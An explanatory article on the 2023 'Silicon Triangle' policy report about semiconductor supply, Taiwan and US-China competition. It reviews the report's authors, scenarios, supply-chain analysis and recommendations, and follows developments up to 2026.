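# The Silicon Triangle report on semiconductors, Taiwan and US-China competition

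## What is the Silicon Triangle report, who wrote it and how was it received?

*Silicon Triangle: The United States, Taiwan, China, and Global Semiconductor Security* is a book-length policy report that Larry Diamond, James O. Ellis Jr. and Orville Schell (2023) edited for two American organizations, the Hoover Institution (a policy research center at Stanford University) and the Asia Society's Center on U.S.-China Relations. It is about computer chips, or semiconductors, and the risk of making so many of them in one place. The United States and China both depend on chips from Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 24 million people that China claims as its territory. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) alone makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

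The editors ask how the United States can protect itself against disruptions to the chip supply and compete better in the industry, how it can do so without weakening Taiwan, and how it and its partners should respond to China's state-funded effort to build its own chip industry.

### Chips and chip policy in 2022

Logic chips, such as the central processor in a laptop and the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI models, process data. Memory chips store data, either briefly while a program runs (DRAM) or for the long term (NAND flash). In the technical chapter of *Silicon Triangle*, the Stanford engineers H.-S. Philip Wong and Jim Plummer put logic at 44 percent of the industry's 2022 revenue and memory at 23 percent. The rest came from chips that deal with the physical world, for instance by charging a battery or picking up a radio signal.

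Manufacturers label each generation of their production technology, or process node, in nanometers (nm). A smaller number means a newer process and, for logic chips, more computing power. The number once measured a real component, but Wong and Plummer explain that it is now mostly a marketing label and that different companies' labels do not match. For example, Intel's 10nm process is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7nm. The term "leading-edge" has no fixed cutoff either. The editors' introduction gives logic chips below 16nm as an example, while elsewhere the book describes the most sophisticated chips as those below 7nm.

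A chip factory is called a fab. Intel designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. A fabless company, such as Nvidia or Qualcomm, only designs chips and pays a foundry, such as TSMC, to make them.

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, was part of the background to the report. Schell, Diamond and Ellis write in the book's introduction, *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*, that the law put $52.7 billion into the domestic chip industry. Of that, $39 billion was for factory subsidies, and the law added a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories and their equipment.

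Then, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred sales to China of the American tools and technology its firms would need to make logic chips at 16nm or below. The controls also made it hard for Chinese designers to have their best chips made at TSMC. According to *High Technology Competition*, an online book chapter, the controls also stopped Nvidia from shipping its A100 and H100 AI chips to Chinese customers and restricted American staff from supporting Chinese chip development.

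That December, the department added 36 Chinese chip companies to its Entity List, whose members need a license to buy American technology. It also applied the foreign direct product rule to 21 other Chinese organizations. This rule extends the restriction to goods that companies in third countries make with American technology.

Both policies came about a year into the group's work, and much of its advice is about how to extend or fix them.

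### The working group and its rules

The group first met in the autumn of 2021 and held more than a dozen roundtables and review meetings over the next eighteen months. In August 2022 a delegation went to Taiwan, shortly after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island and Beijing responded with live-fire exercises around it. According to a Hoover Institution press release, the delegation met President Tsai Ing-wen, her cabinet and leaders of the chip industry.

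The three editors led the project. Diamond is a Hoover scholar of democracy who co-chairs its projects on Taiwan and on Chinese influence abroad. Ellis is a retired admiral who commanded American carrier forces off Taiwan during the crisis of 1996, and later US Strategic Command. Schell directs the Asia Society center and has written a dozen books on China. Other members wrote the nine chapters:

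| Chapter | Authors | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mary Kay Magistad, former China correspondent | Scenarios for 2032 |
| 2 | H.-S. Philip Wong and Jim Plummer, electrical engineers | Chip technology and the structure of the industry |
| 3 | Christopher Ford, former State Department official | Protecting US supply in the near term |
| 4 | Edlyn V. Levine, physicist and investor; Don Rosenberg, former Qualcomm general counsel | Long-term US competitiveness |
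| 5 | Kharis Templeman, Taiwan specialist; Oriana Skylar Mastro, scholar of China's military | Cooperation with Taiwan |
| 6 | David J. Teece and Greg Linden, economists | Allies and partners |
| 7 | Matthew Pottinger, former deputy national security advisor | Using chips to deter Beijing |
| 8 | Glenn Tiffert, historian of modern China | China's chip industry |
| 9 | Robert Daly and Matthew Turpin, US-China policy specialists | Unfair competition by Chinese chip firms |

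Chapter 3 had a second author, though the title page credits only Ford. In *Silicon Triangle* (2023), a note on his website, the New Paradigms Forum, Ford wrote that a Chinese-American colleague had made "enormous contributions" to the chapter and then removed his own name because the Chinese Communist Party might retaliate against his family in China. The report names the students who did two years of background research, and the editors say in the acknowledgments that the students' words often appear directly in the text.

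The list of working group participants at the back of the book has 36 names, and some other members asked to stay anonymous. Fourteen of the 36 held posts at the Hoover Institution. Many are former officials, from administrations of both parties. In the 1990s, Charlene Barshefsky was US trade representative and Laura Tyson chaired the Council of Economic Advisers. H.R. McMaster, Pottinger, Turpin, Ford and Nazak Nikakhtar served between 2017 and 2021.

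Several members also had a professional stake in the subject. Wong was TSMC's vice president for corporate research from 2018 to 2020 and stayed on as chief scientist in an advisory role. Jimmy Goodrich was vice president for global policy at the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip companies. Rosenberg had recently retired from Qualcomm, Turpin advised the software company Palantir, and Gary Rieschel founded the venture capital firm Qiming in Shanghai.

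The editors disclose all of this, and members took part as individuals, not on behalf of their employers. Their affiliations still matter when judging the advice, because the group favors subsidies and tax breaks that would help chip manufacturers, including TSMC, and debates export controls that would reduce some American companies' sales. Wong's advisory role is the only current post on the list at a Taiwanese organization. Taiwanese views mostly reached the group through the delegation and other outside conversations.

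Neither institution takes responsibility for the opinions in the report. The authors signed their own chapters, and taking part did not mean endorsing everything in the book. The editors collect the recommendations in a concluding chapter. Schell and colleagues, however, describe these recommendations as the "broad consensus" of the group unless otherwise noted, with the three editors as "final arbiters".

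The Hoover Institution's *Conclusion and Discussion of Recommendations* (2023) notes disagreements in stock phrases. It uses "some in our working group" to introduce a minority position or a split, and "a majority of members" where the editors are willing to say which side had more support. It gives no vote counts and doesn't name the dissenters.

The executive summary sometimes omits these markers, so readers need the conclusion to see what the group agreed on. In the summary, the editors recommend screening both inbound and outbound investment in critical technologies. In the conclusion, they say that "some" members want a government body to have new powers to review and restrict outbound investment. The summary also omits the markers from a proposal for wider controls on equipment for making older chips, which the editors themselves call controversial.

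### Four futures for 2032

Members disagreed about where US-China relations were heading, so the group began with a scenario exercise. Magistad (2023) describes it in the first chapter, *Scenarios for Future US-China Competition*. In scenario planning, which the oil company Shell pioneered, a group picks the uncertainties that matter most, imagines a future for each combination of outcomes and asks what it would want to have done in each, rather than forecasting which will happen. Lawrence Wilkinson, who co-founded the consultancy that made the technique popular, led the exercise.

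The full group proposed more than 200 forces that could shape the decade to 2032. A smaller team of retired officers, economists, China specialists and chip experts met over three months in 2022 and cut these to 40, then to two. One was whether world trade would be open or would split into blocs. The other was whether the United States and its partners would keep the lead in technology, chips included, or lose it to China. Crossing the two gives four futures:

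| | Trade in blocs | Open trade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US and partners lead in technology | Cold War 2.0 | Great-Power Happy Hour |
| China leads in technology | Downward Spiral | The China Dream |

In the Cold War 2.0 scenario, an American bloc and a Chinese bloc still trade with each other, but trade is harder and more expensive. China threatens Taiwan without seizing it. TSMC spreads its production over more countries, and tight state control holds back Chinese innovation.

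In Great-Power Happy Hour, the optimistic scenario, a weaker China takes part in an open economy under Western rules, and Taiwan prospers with its status unchanged. A "Semiconductor Coordinating Council" aligns the export controls, subsidies and chip taxes of the United States and its partners. This coordination makes the partners comfortable selling to China.

In Downward Spiral, China makes its own leading-edge chips and takes Taiwan by force, but gains less from the takeover than its leaders had hoped. TSMC's workers scatter, some to Samsung and Intel. China uses its hold on older chips and critical minerals to pressure other countries. Magistad blames much of this future on the United States' political polarization and its failure to invest in education and research.

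In the China Dream scenario, China runs an open and mostly peaceful world order. Taiwan joins the People's Republic voluntarily after the Kuomintang, the party more inclined toward closer ties with Beijing, wins power and negotiates terms. TSMC now works with China, and the United States increasingly depends on China for advanced chips.

War is not one of the two variables, which is a little odd because Magistad puts war or a similar disruption first in a list of sixteen forces ranked roughly by influence. A conflict over Taiwan appears only as an event in one of the four futures, where China is already ahead. The grid has no place for a war that starts while the United States still leads and TSMC's fabs are still irreplaceable, which is the main concern of the rest of the book.

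On probability, the team was confident about one thing. It thought it "all but certain" that at least the early years of the decade would move toward blocs, a trend that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the allied response had strengthened. It was much less sure what would follow. It described four likely paths:

- from Cold War 2.0 to Great-Power Happy Hour, as the American bloc wins over nonaligned countries;
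- from Downward Spiral to the China Dream, as a confident China opens up;
- a decade stuck in one of the two divided worlds;
- a struggle in which the lead passes between the two sides.

The team also discussed which future would best serve American interests, but Magistad never names one. Great-Power Happy Hour is the obvious candidate, since everything goes so well for the United States in it. She does report that some members ranked the China Dream last, below even Downward Spiral, because they thought a turbulent world would give the United States more chances to regain its leadership than a peaceful one under China. She adds that many developing countries might disagree and care more about stability than about who is in charge.

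The exercise shaped the advice in two ways that are not fully consistent. First, the team used it to separate "contingent" actions, which help in some futures and hurt in others, from "robust" ones, which help or at least do no harm in all four. Only robust actions went into the chapter's list of principles. These include a public agency to collect data on chip supply, larger stocks of chips, immigration rules that attract scientists and engineers, and help for Taiwan's defense.

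Magistad does not show how each principle fared in each future, and at least one seems unlikely to be harmless in all of them. That principle is to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools from China or its close partners. In the China Dream, where China makes the best chips and restricts supplies of raw materials to keep its lead, such a ban would achieve little and could invite retaliation.

The report also used its scenario grid as a forecast. The Hoover Institution's concluding chapter opens its recommendations by stating that "we are moving toward a world of intensified trade among like-minded nations", then makes the appeal of the American-led bloc a framing principle for US chip policy. That advice is for the futures in the left-hand column of the grid. It may well have been the right bet, but a reader who has been told that the recommendations suit every plausible future could miss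 that it is a bet.

### Launch and reception

The editors published an article in *Foreign Affairs* on 17 July 2023 that, according to the Asia Society's announcement, *New Report*, sets out the key recommendations. The Hoover Institution launched the report at its Washington office the next day. The 424-page paperback of *Silicon Triangle* came out in October. Hoover also released a podcast episode that month, also titled *Silicon Triangle* (2023), in which Magistad and Templeman discussed the four scenarios.

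Some of the praise came from people close to the project. The Hoover Institution itself called the report "groundbreaking" in its press release and its account of the launch. The keynote speaker, Senator Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican who had worked for years under Hoover's director, Condoleezza Rice, commended the group for "exceptional work". According to Hoover's transcript of the event, he also described himself as Hoover's biggest fan and said he had read the executive summary but not the book. Goodrich, a member of the working group who asked the first question, called it "a great report" and said he was still working through parts of it.

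Sullivan raised a substantive concern that if the United States moved much of its chip supply away from Taiwan, others might conclude that it no longer had a reason to defend the island. He wanted any such move to come with a clear commitment to stay. In the discussion afterward, Ellis added that Chinese messaging in Taiwan already presented the American interest as purely transactional, and he argued for bringing Taiwan into the planning from the start.

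An Intel representative asked the most searching questions. He liked what he had seen so far, especially the tax proposals, but doubted they would be enough. He said chips from American fabs would still cost more and asked what would persuade designers such as Apple or Nvidia to buy them. Diamond asked what further incentives he wanted, suggested that the government could also subsidize some of the labor, and said the full set of tax measures would already make a significant difference.

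The Intel representative also asked whether US export controls were already depriving American companies of research funding by cutting off their sales to China. Members of the group had warned that cheap Chinese chips could take away the revenue that Western companies spend on research. Intel had an interest in the answer because it sold to China and was investing billions of dollars in new American fabs. Turpin did not dispute the premise. He replied that national security has costs and that companies would have to adjust their business models, but he did not say how large a cost would be too large.

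## How does the report explain chip supply and AI's dependence on it?

The report covers the chip industry mostly in its second chapter, *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, by Wong and Plummer. They describe companies so specialized that each stage of the supply chain depends on a handful of them, often in one or two countries.

### The four production steps

Making a chip begins with design. Engineers start from circuit blocks that already work, called IP (intellectual property) cores. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange the blocks, simulate the design and check it for errors. A modern chip can have hundreds of billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing, so designers describe what the chip should do and the software works out much of the circuitry.

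The next step is to develop the production technology, which means choosing which machines and materials to use, and in what order, across hundreds or thousands of operations. Wong and Plummer compare a chip design to a recipe and fabrication to cooking it. Developing the production technology is then like planning the restaurant, including its menu and kitchen.

In fabrication, the fab prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer and uses chemicals to etch the patterns or deposit new material. In the last step, test and assembly, workers test the finished wafer, cut it into chips (called dies), and package them for use in a product, often together with other chips.

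Wong and Plummer say that policy discussions often ignore the development of production technology, although it is one of the biggest barriers to entering the industry. Much of the knowledge is tacit. Engineers learn it by running the process and can't fully write it down. A company tries out a new process at small scale, often at the same site as the fab and with some of the same people, and adjusts it until enough of the chips work. It also needs customers and equipment makers to share their plans long before there is anything to sell. The work takes a lot of skilled staff. As of 2022, 51 percent of TSMC's employees had at least a master's degree.

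Intel is probably the best evidence for this argument, though Wong and Plummer use it mainly to explain TSMC's rise. Intel had decades of experience and was the most visible early backer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest method of printing circuits. Even so, its 14nm process came a year late and its 10nm process three years late, and Wong and Plummer expected its 7nm process to be at least two years late. Intel went from three years ahead to three years behind. If Intel could not keep up, a government can't expect to gain the ability to make advanced chips just by paying for a factory and its machines.

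### What an Nvidia accelerator depends on

Wong and Plummer list the industry's choke points, mostly with data from 2020 and 2021:

| Choke point | Leading countries | Main companies | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | US | Nvidia, Qualcomm, Broadcom | Over 90% of advanced-logic design |
| Design software | US | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens (German owner, US headquarters for this business) | 85% of the market |
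| IP cores | UK | Arm | Dominant in phones and tablets |
| Manufacturing equipment | US, Japan, Netherlands | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron; ASML | US firms over 50% in five major categories; ASML 100% of EUV machines |
| Photoresist (light-sensitive coating) processing | Japan | JSR, TOK, Sumitomo Chemical, Shin-Etsu | About 90% |
| Leading-edge logic production | Taiwan | TSMC | Two to three years ahead |
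| Memory | South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix | 75% of DRAM, 45% of NAND |

Some of these figures differ slightly from the chapter's text, where Wong and Plummer put Samsung only one to two years behind TSMC. They also give Samsung 44 percent of the DRAM market and SK Hynix 22 to 27 percent, a total of about 70 percent, not 75. The table also includes chips made from special materials such as silicon carbide, but no company clearly leads that market, so it is hardly a choke point.

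An Nvidia AI accelerator illustrates the supply chain, though the chapter doesn't follow a single product through it. Nvidia designs the accelerator in the United States, using software from the three EDA companies. If the product also includes a general-purpose processor, Nvidia may license the core from Arm in Britain.

Nvidia depends on TSMC for its production technology, which TSMC has spent years developing with toolmakers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Nvidia's engineers work with TSMC from early in the design, because each side has to make compromises to suit the other.

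TSMC then fabricates the chip. It prints the finest patterns with ASML's EUV machines and uses American and Japanese tools to etch, deposit and inspect the layers. Japanese companies supply much of the photoresist and many of the high-purity chemicals. The blank wafers come mostly from Asia.

The accelerator needs memory close by. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), a chapter in a yearly survey of new technologies, AI systems use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips with wires running vertically through them. SK Hynix in South Korea was at first the only maker. During assembly, the packaging plant places the memory and the processor side by side on an interposer, a base that carries data between them faster and with less energy than an ordinary circuit board.

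Nvidia needs all of these suppliers to ship the product, but some failures would affect it sooner than others. If ASML stopped delivering machines, TSMC could keep using the ones it had as long as someone serviced them. If TSMC's fabs stopped, Nvidia would have nothing to sell once its stock ran out.

### The 90 percent figure

The report's best-known number is the share of leading-edge chips that come from Taiwan. Diamond and colleagues say "more than 90 percent" twice in the introduction, once for TSMC alone and once for all of Taiwan. They don't define "leading-edge" either time, and their 16nm example is looser than the 10nm cutoff that Wong and Plummer generally use.

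The 90 percent figure is hard to believe with a 16nm cutoff, because that would include Intel's and Samsung's 14nm and 10nm output and the 14nm chips of the Chinese foundry SMIC. The figure is much more plausible below 10nm, where only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make chips at commercial scale. This cutoff still slightly favors TSMC, since it excludes Intel's 10nm process but includes TSMC's comparable 7nm. At 5nm and below, Samsung was TSMC's only competitor.

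The 90 percent figure for Taiwan's share is reasonable for the newest logic chips, but not for chips in general, or even for fairly advanced ones. *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hearing* (2026), a staff memo from the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, lists Taiwan with 19 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2022. China had 21 percent, South Korea 17, Japan 16 and the United States 10.

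Leading-edge chips are also a small part of the total. Wong and Plummer report that processes below 10nm made up less than 5 percent of world capacity in 2019. They took this figure from a study that Goodrich, a member of the working group, co-wrote for the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group.

Such a small share of capacity can matter so much mainly because advanced chips earn a lot of revenue and buyers have no equivalent substitute. TSMC's 7nm and 5nm lines brought in more than half of its sales in 2022. Wong and Plummer give the example of the iPhone 13, which Apple designed around a 5nm chip and could not have built with an older one. An AI developer could use more chips of an older type, but would need more electricity and space for the same work. The 5 percent figure is also out of date, because TSMC's 5nm and 3nm lines went into production after 2019.

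### Mature chips and the cost of fabs

Most products need older chips too. A car contains hundreds or even thousands of chips, many of them made at 40nm or above, and the manufacturer can't finish it if one is missing. The 2021 shortage reduced car production by 7.7 million, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. Weapons have the same problem. A Javelin anti-tank missile takes more than 250 chips. The US military buys less than 2 percent of the world's chips, so it has little influence over what manufacturers produce.

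Wong and Plummer also point out that only some mature chips are cheap, outdated versions of advanced ones. Others are specialty products, such as sensors, power controllers and radiation-resistant chips, and companies put a lot of work into adapting older processes to make them. A carmaker short of power controllers can't use 3nm processors instead.

Building fabs in response to a shortage can create excess capacity, because a new leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion and adds a lot of capacity at once. If ten equal fabs exactly meet demand, and demand grows by 4 percent a year, an eleventh fab adds 10 percent to capacity and takes about two and a half years to fill. If two companies each build a fab in response to the same shortage, filling both takes nearly five years. Prices fall in the meantime, and the owners still have to pay for the fabs.

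Fabs also take years to build, so a shortage may end before new ones open. In July 2022, for example, the week Congress passed the CHIPS Act, Intel reported a quarterly loss and cut its investment plans because demand was weakening. Wong and Plummer say the memory of such busts makes manufacturers reluctant to expand, particularly in mature chips, where profits are generally lower.

Their model assumes that demand grows gradually, which has not been true of AI chips. TSMC's revenue in dollars rose 41 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, as 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said that supply was still far short of demand and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their requests. TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in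 2026. This spending seems sensible while demand keeps growing at this rate, but if AI companies cut their orders, the same economics could produce a much larger bust than in 2022.

### After simple miniaturization

For about fifty years, chipmakers improved chips mainly by shrinking their components. Each generation reduced a component's length and width to about 0.7 times their previous size, which roughly halved its area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) and let twice as many fit on a chip. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years while costs fall, depended on this shrinking.

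Wong and Plummer argue that this route is nearing its limit, mainly because each further step costs so much more. According to data in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, the cost of a transistor fell roughly as Moore's law predicted until 2012, then began to level off.

Companies can still improve chips in other ways. They can stack circuits, which Wong and Plummer compare to building high-rises in Manhattan. They can make a processor as several smaller chips, called chiplets, and join them through advanced packaging. They can also design a chip for one kind of work, such as training AI models, and leave out whatever that work doesn't need.

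Stacking chips and packing them closely also concentrates heat. A rack of 72 Nvidia B200 accelerators gives off about 120 kilowatts, four times the output of a furnace for a large house.

With so many options, it is harder to predict who will lead. When everyone was shrinking the same components, the industry shared an international road map, last published in 2013, and a company could measure how far behind it was. A newcomer might now pick a method that the leaders have neglected. Wong and Plummer give the example of the Chinese company YMTC, which made flash memory by joining separate logic and storage wafers when most competitors ignored the technique. By 2023 they were all considering it.

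The Silicon Triangle describes three ways in which power in the industry could shift. Companies that build whole systems, such as Apple, might take control by combining chiplets from several suppliers. The foundries might become even more powerful because they handle both fabrication and packaging. Or TSMC might stumble during the change and let Intel or another company catch up. The report doesn't say which is most likely.

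So far, the second has happened. Wei said on the October 2026 earnings call that almost every AI company was working with TSMC. According to 张's account of the call, *台积电法说会*, Wei also said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the biggest area a lithography machine can print at once, and that he believed no other company could do this. Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, but TSMC's sales support the general point.

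### How much the report says about AI

The report says little about AI. Its index has no entry for artificial intelligence, graphics processors or high-bandwidth memory. The entries for "AI infrastructure systems" and Nvidia point to the same two pages in the chapter on Chinese competition.

In the technical chapter, Wong and Plummer list AI as one of several products that need leading-edge chips, alongside smartphones and gaming computers. They cite Nvidia's "groundbreaking GPU chips" as an example of how a foundry and a young design company can help each other, and suggest that large customers may develop their own AI accelerators. They don't discuss how much computing power AI developers might want, or what would happen if AI became the industry's largest source of revenue.

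By 2026 that had more or less happened. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce, citing the consultancy Deloitte, puts AI infrastructure at roughly half of all chip revenue, or potentially $500 billion in 2026. At TSMC, high-performance computing made up 68 percent of revenue in the third quarter, compared with 21 percent for smartphones. High-performance computing includes other powerful processors as well as AI accelerators, so the 68 percent figure somewhat overstates AI's share.

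The Silicon Triangle's omissions about AI are understandable, because the group behind it held its last meetings in the spring of 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out. The report was right about several things that AI developers now depend on, including advanced packaging, specialized chips and close cooperation between designers and foundries. It also warned that small design companies couldn't get time on the best production lines because foundries gave priority to large customers. The AI boom has probably made this worse.

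Wong and Plummer's biggest technical miss was on memory chips. They describe these as closer to a commodity than logic chips, because memory chips follow common standards and a device maker can often swap one company's for another's. They expected this to help Chinese companies catch up, and for ordinary DRAM they were largely right. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes Chinese companies selling less advanced parts so cheaply that Samsung and SK Hynix left that part of the market.

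High-bandwidth memory is different because the stacks are hard to make and AI accelerators need enormous amounts of data to avoid sitting idle. An early lead in it helped SK Hynix overtake Samsung as the largest DRAM maker. The chapter explains AI's dependence on Taiwan for processors but never mentions high-bandwidth memory, for which AI was coming to depend on South Korea when the report came out in 2023.

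### Arizona, Intel and Taiwan's share in 2026

When the group was writing, TSMC (2022) planned to start making 4nm chips in Arizona in 2024 and 3nm chips in 2026. The Arizona fab has made 4nm chips in volume since late 2024, as planned, with yields (the share of chips that work) comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. TSMC can evidently move its tacit knowledge abroad when it wants to, at least for a process it has already mastered at home.

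Apple expects to get more than 100 million chips from the site in 2026. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that one device can contain several of these chips and that Apple hasn't said what share of its supply they make up.

TSMC's 3nm fab in Arizona is behind schedule. TSMC had postponed its start to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). TSMC began mass-producing 2nm chips in late 2025, but its target for making them in Arizona is the end of the decade. In the third quarter of 2026, 3nm and 2nm chips together brought in 41 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, and its Arizona fabs could not yet make either.

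Virtually all chips made in America still go to Taiwan for packaging, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and TSMC only started early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but its customers would have trouble turning them into finished processors.

Intel could in principle give American customers an alternative to TSMC. Wong and Plummer doubted that Intel would regain the lead soon, and the 2026 Stanford review still describes it as "in trouble". Some analysts and former directors want Intel to separate its design business from its fabs. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent, with the right to buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry business.

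The 90 percent figure is still in use. The Stanford review gives it as TSMC's share of advanced chip production in 2024, citing an article from the investment site The Motley Fool, and sets no cutoff for "advanced". The difference between TSMC's share and Taiwan's is starting to matter, because chips TSMC makes in Arizona count toward the company's share but not Taiwan's.

That difference will grow if TSMC carries out its $265 billion plan for the United States. The plan covers 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). But over the next few years, TSMC also intends to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and five or six in the rest of the world.

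## What does the report recommend for the United States at home and with Taiwan?

Ford's *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers* proposes paying for enough domestic production and stored chips to reduce the harm if a blockade, war or natural disaster cut off supply from Asia. The working group did not want the United States to make all its own chips.

Subsidies on the scale of the CHIPS Act would add only a small share of world chip production. Ford cites a 2020 industry study that projected the US share would fall from 12 percent to 10 percent by 2030 without subsidies, and rise to 14 percent with $50 billion of them, roughly what the act provided. The difference is about four percentage points. Ford's minimum standard for success is two fabs that make leading-class logic chips at competitive yields within the law's five years. TSMC's first Arizona fab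 counts as one, and its second should open at about the time the five years run out.

Ford would leave businesses to handle ordinary shortages. In 2020 carmakers cancelled their chip orders, electronics companies took the capacity, and Huawei stockpiled chips because it expected more US sanctions. When car sales recovered, the fabs were full. Ford thinks carmakers would probably have run short even if the United States had made every chip it used.

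### Grants, data and stockpiles

In the Hoover Institution's concluding chapter, the editors recommend subsidizing a "modest amount" of capacity where American industry can't compete on cost. They would let companies from partner countries compete for the money on equal terms, because the aim is to get working fabs quickly and the best builders may be Taiwanese or Korean. They want the grants to go to several companies, with some support for mature chips, memory and packaging, and they oppose attaching new regulations to the money.

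The Commerce Department did divide the money among several companies, awarding up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC and $4.7 billion to Samsung by the end of 2024. The government's stake in Intel, which the Trump administration took in return for grants Intel had already won, fits the advice less well. The editors had rejected direct government involvement in chipmaking. A minority stake falls short of that, but it gives the government a financial reason to favor Intel over the foreign companies it was supposed to treat equally.

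The group also wants a chip data agency modeled on the Energy Information Administration, which Congress created after the oil crises of the 1970s and empowered to make energy companies report data. Ford argues that officials now know as little about chips as they once did about oil. In September 2021 the Commerce Department asked chip companies and their customers for details such as sales, inventories and each product's top three buyers, but the request was voluntary and poorly received.

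Ford suggests requiring licenses for chip-related exports and approving them routinely, solely to create a record. He also says the CHIPS Act set aside $2.3 billion for supply chain analysis, though his own breakdown of the law's funding has no such item. In 2023 the Commerce Department opened a Supply Chain Center, but it covers many industries.

Ford explains that a national stockpile of chips would be harder to keep than the oil reserves countries already have. Leading-edge chips are expensive and lose value as soon as better ones appear. Mature chips keep their value longer, but there are too many kinds to store. Texas Instruments alone makes as many as 18,000 types, and the whole industry has 200,000 to 300,000 product lines at any one time. Memory chips would be easier to store because they are more interchangeable, but that also makes a stockpile less necessary, since buyers are less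 likely to lose every supplier at once. Ford also doubts that the government would maintain a stockpile well, because it let its pandemic supplies run down.

The group prefers that chip users keep larger stocks themselves. The Defense Department would buy key chips for a weapon several years ahead, or for the weapon's whole life. It already does this for some systems, but Ford warns that the department plans for peacetime use, and a war would use up missiles much faster. Private companies would get a 25 percent tax credit on chip inventories above 45 days' supply.

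A company that uses $1 million of chips a day and holds a 75-day supply would get no credit for the first 45 days' stock. The other 30 days' stock is worth $30 million, so the credit would be $7.5 million if it applies to the value of the excess.

Neither Ford nor the editors specify this, or whether the company could claim again the next year for the same stock. Suppose that storage, borrowing and obsolescence cost 10 percent of the chips' value a year, or $3 million. A single payment would cover those costs for two and a half years, while a yearly payment would give the company an annual profit of $4.5 million for holding the extra stock.

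Even 75 days is a fairly small reserve. Ford gives the normal wait for a chip order as twelve weeks, or 84 days, so even if the company found another supplier on the first day of a crisis, it would run out before the new chips arrived. Introducing the credit during a shortage would also encourage every buyer to hoard, as Huawei did. The large package of business tax breaks that Congress passed in July 2025 did not include an inventory credit.

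### Taxes and permits

Ford calls subsidies "a bridge to nowhere" unless the United States also becomes a cheaper and easier place to build. Companies spend many times more on fabs than the government gives in grants, so he thinks tax rules affect where they invest more than grants do. Equipment accounts for well over half the cost of a new fab. The group therefore wants to let companies deduct the full cost of equipment and research in the year they spend the money, and wants Congress to extend the CHIPS Act's 25 percent tax credit.

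These tax breaks differ in value. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment and pays the 21 percent federal tax rate. Deducting the cost evenly over five years saves it $420 million a year, or $2.1 billion in total. Deducting it all at once saves the same $2.1 billion immediately, which is worth about $290 million more at an interest rate of 8 percent. The 25 percent credit on the same equipment is worth $2.5 billion, ignoring how the two interact. The argument that taxes matter more than grants therefore depends mainly on the credit, which is itself a subsidy.

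Ford cites an estimate that the credit would be worth up to $24 billion in total, well below the $39 billion in factory grants. Companies have announced more than $825 billion of chip projects in the United States since the CHIPS Act, according to the Korean news site iNews24. If only $150 billion of that qualified at the current 35 percent rate, the credit would cost more than $52 billion.

Congress set that rate in the July 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The higher rate of up to 35 percent applies to projects that enter service after 2025, according to *Section 48D Credit Opportunities for Semiconductor Manufacturing and Production Equipment Companies*, a guide from the accounting firm BDO. The law also restored the immediate deduction for equipment and for research done in the United States. These changes match the group's advice, but the chip industry had lobbied for such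 changes for years, so the match doesn't show that Congress followed the group.

But Congress did not extend the credit, and companies must begin construction by 31 December 2026 to qualify. A separate 2025 bill, the *Building Advanced Semiconductors Investment Credit Act*, would have moved the deadline to the end of 2030. In *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*, the Senate Finance Committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat promise to work for an extension. SEMI, a trade association for the chip supply chain, has lobbied for one too. On 19 November 2026 Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a five-year extension, which went to the Finance Committee.

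Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a blog post for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should let the credit expire because it subsidizes data centers and the AI boom. Demand is so strong that companies would surely build many of the fabs without the credit, but they might build them in Asia, where costs are lower, and the group cares where the fabs are. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argues that a long guarantee would attract more investment than a temporarily higher rate, because companies take years to choose a site, get permits and build, according to iNews24.

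The group is also concerned about permits. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of projects they fund, so accepting a CHIPS Act grant could delay a fab. The shorter review takes about eighteen months, and Ford says the full one takes four and a half years on average. Chipmakers introduce a new leading-edge process about every two years, so Ford concludes that American fabs would fall "progressively further behind".

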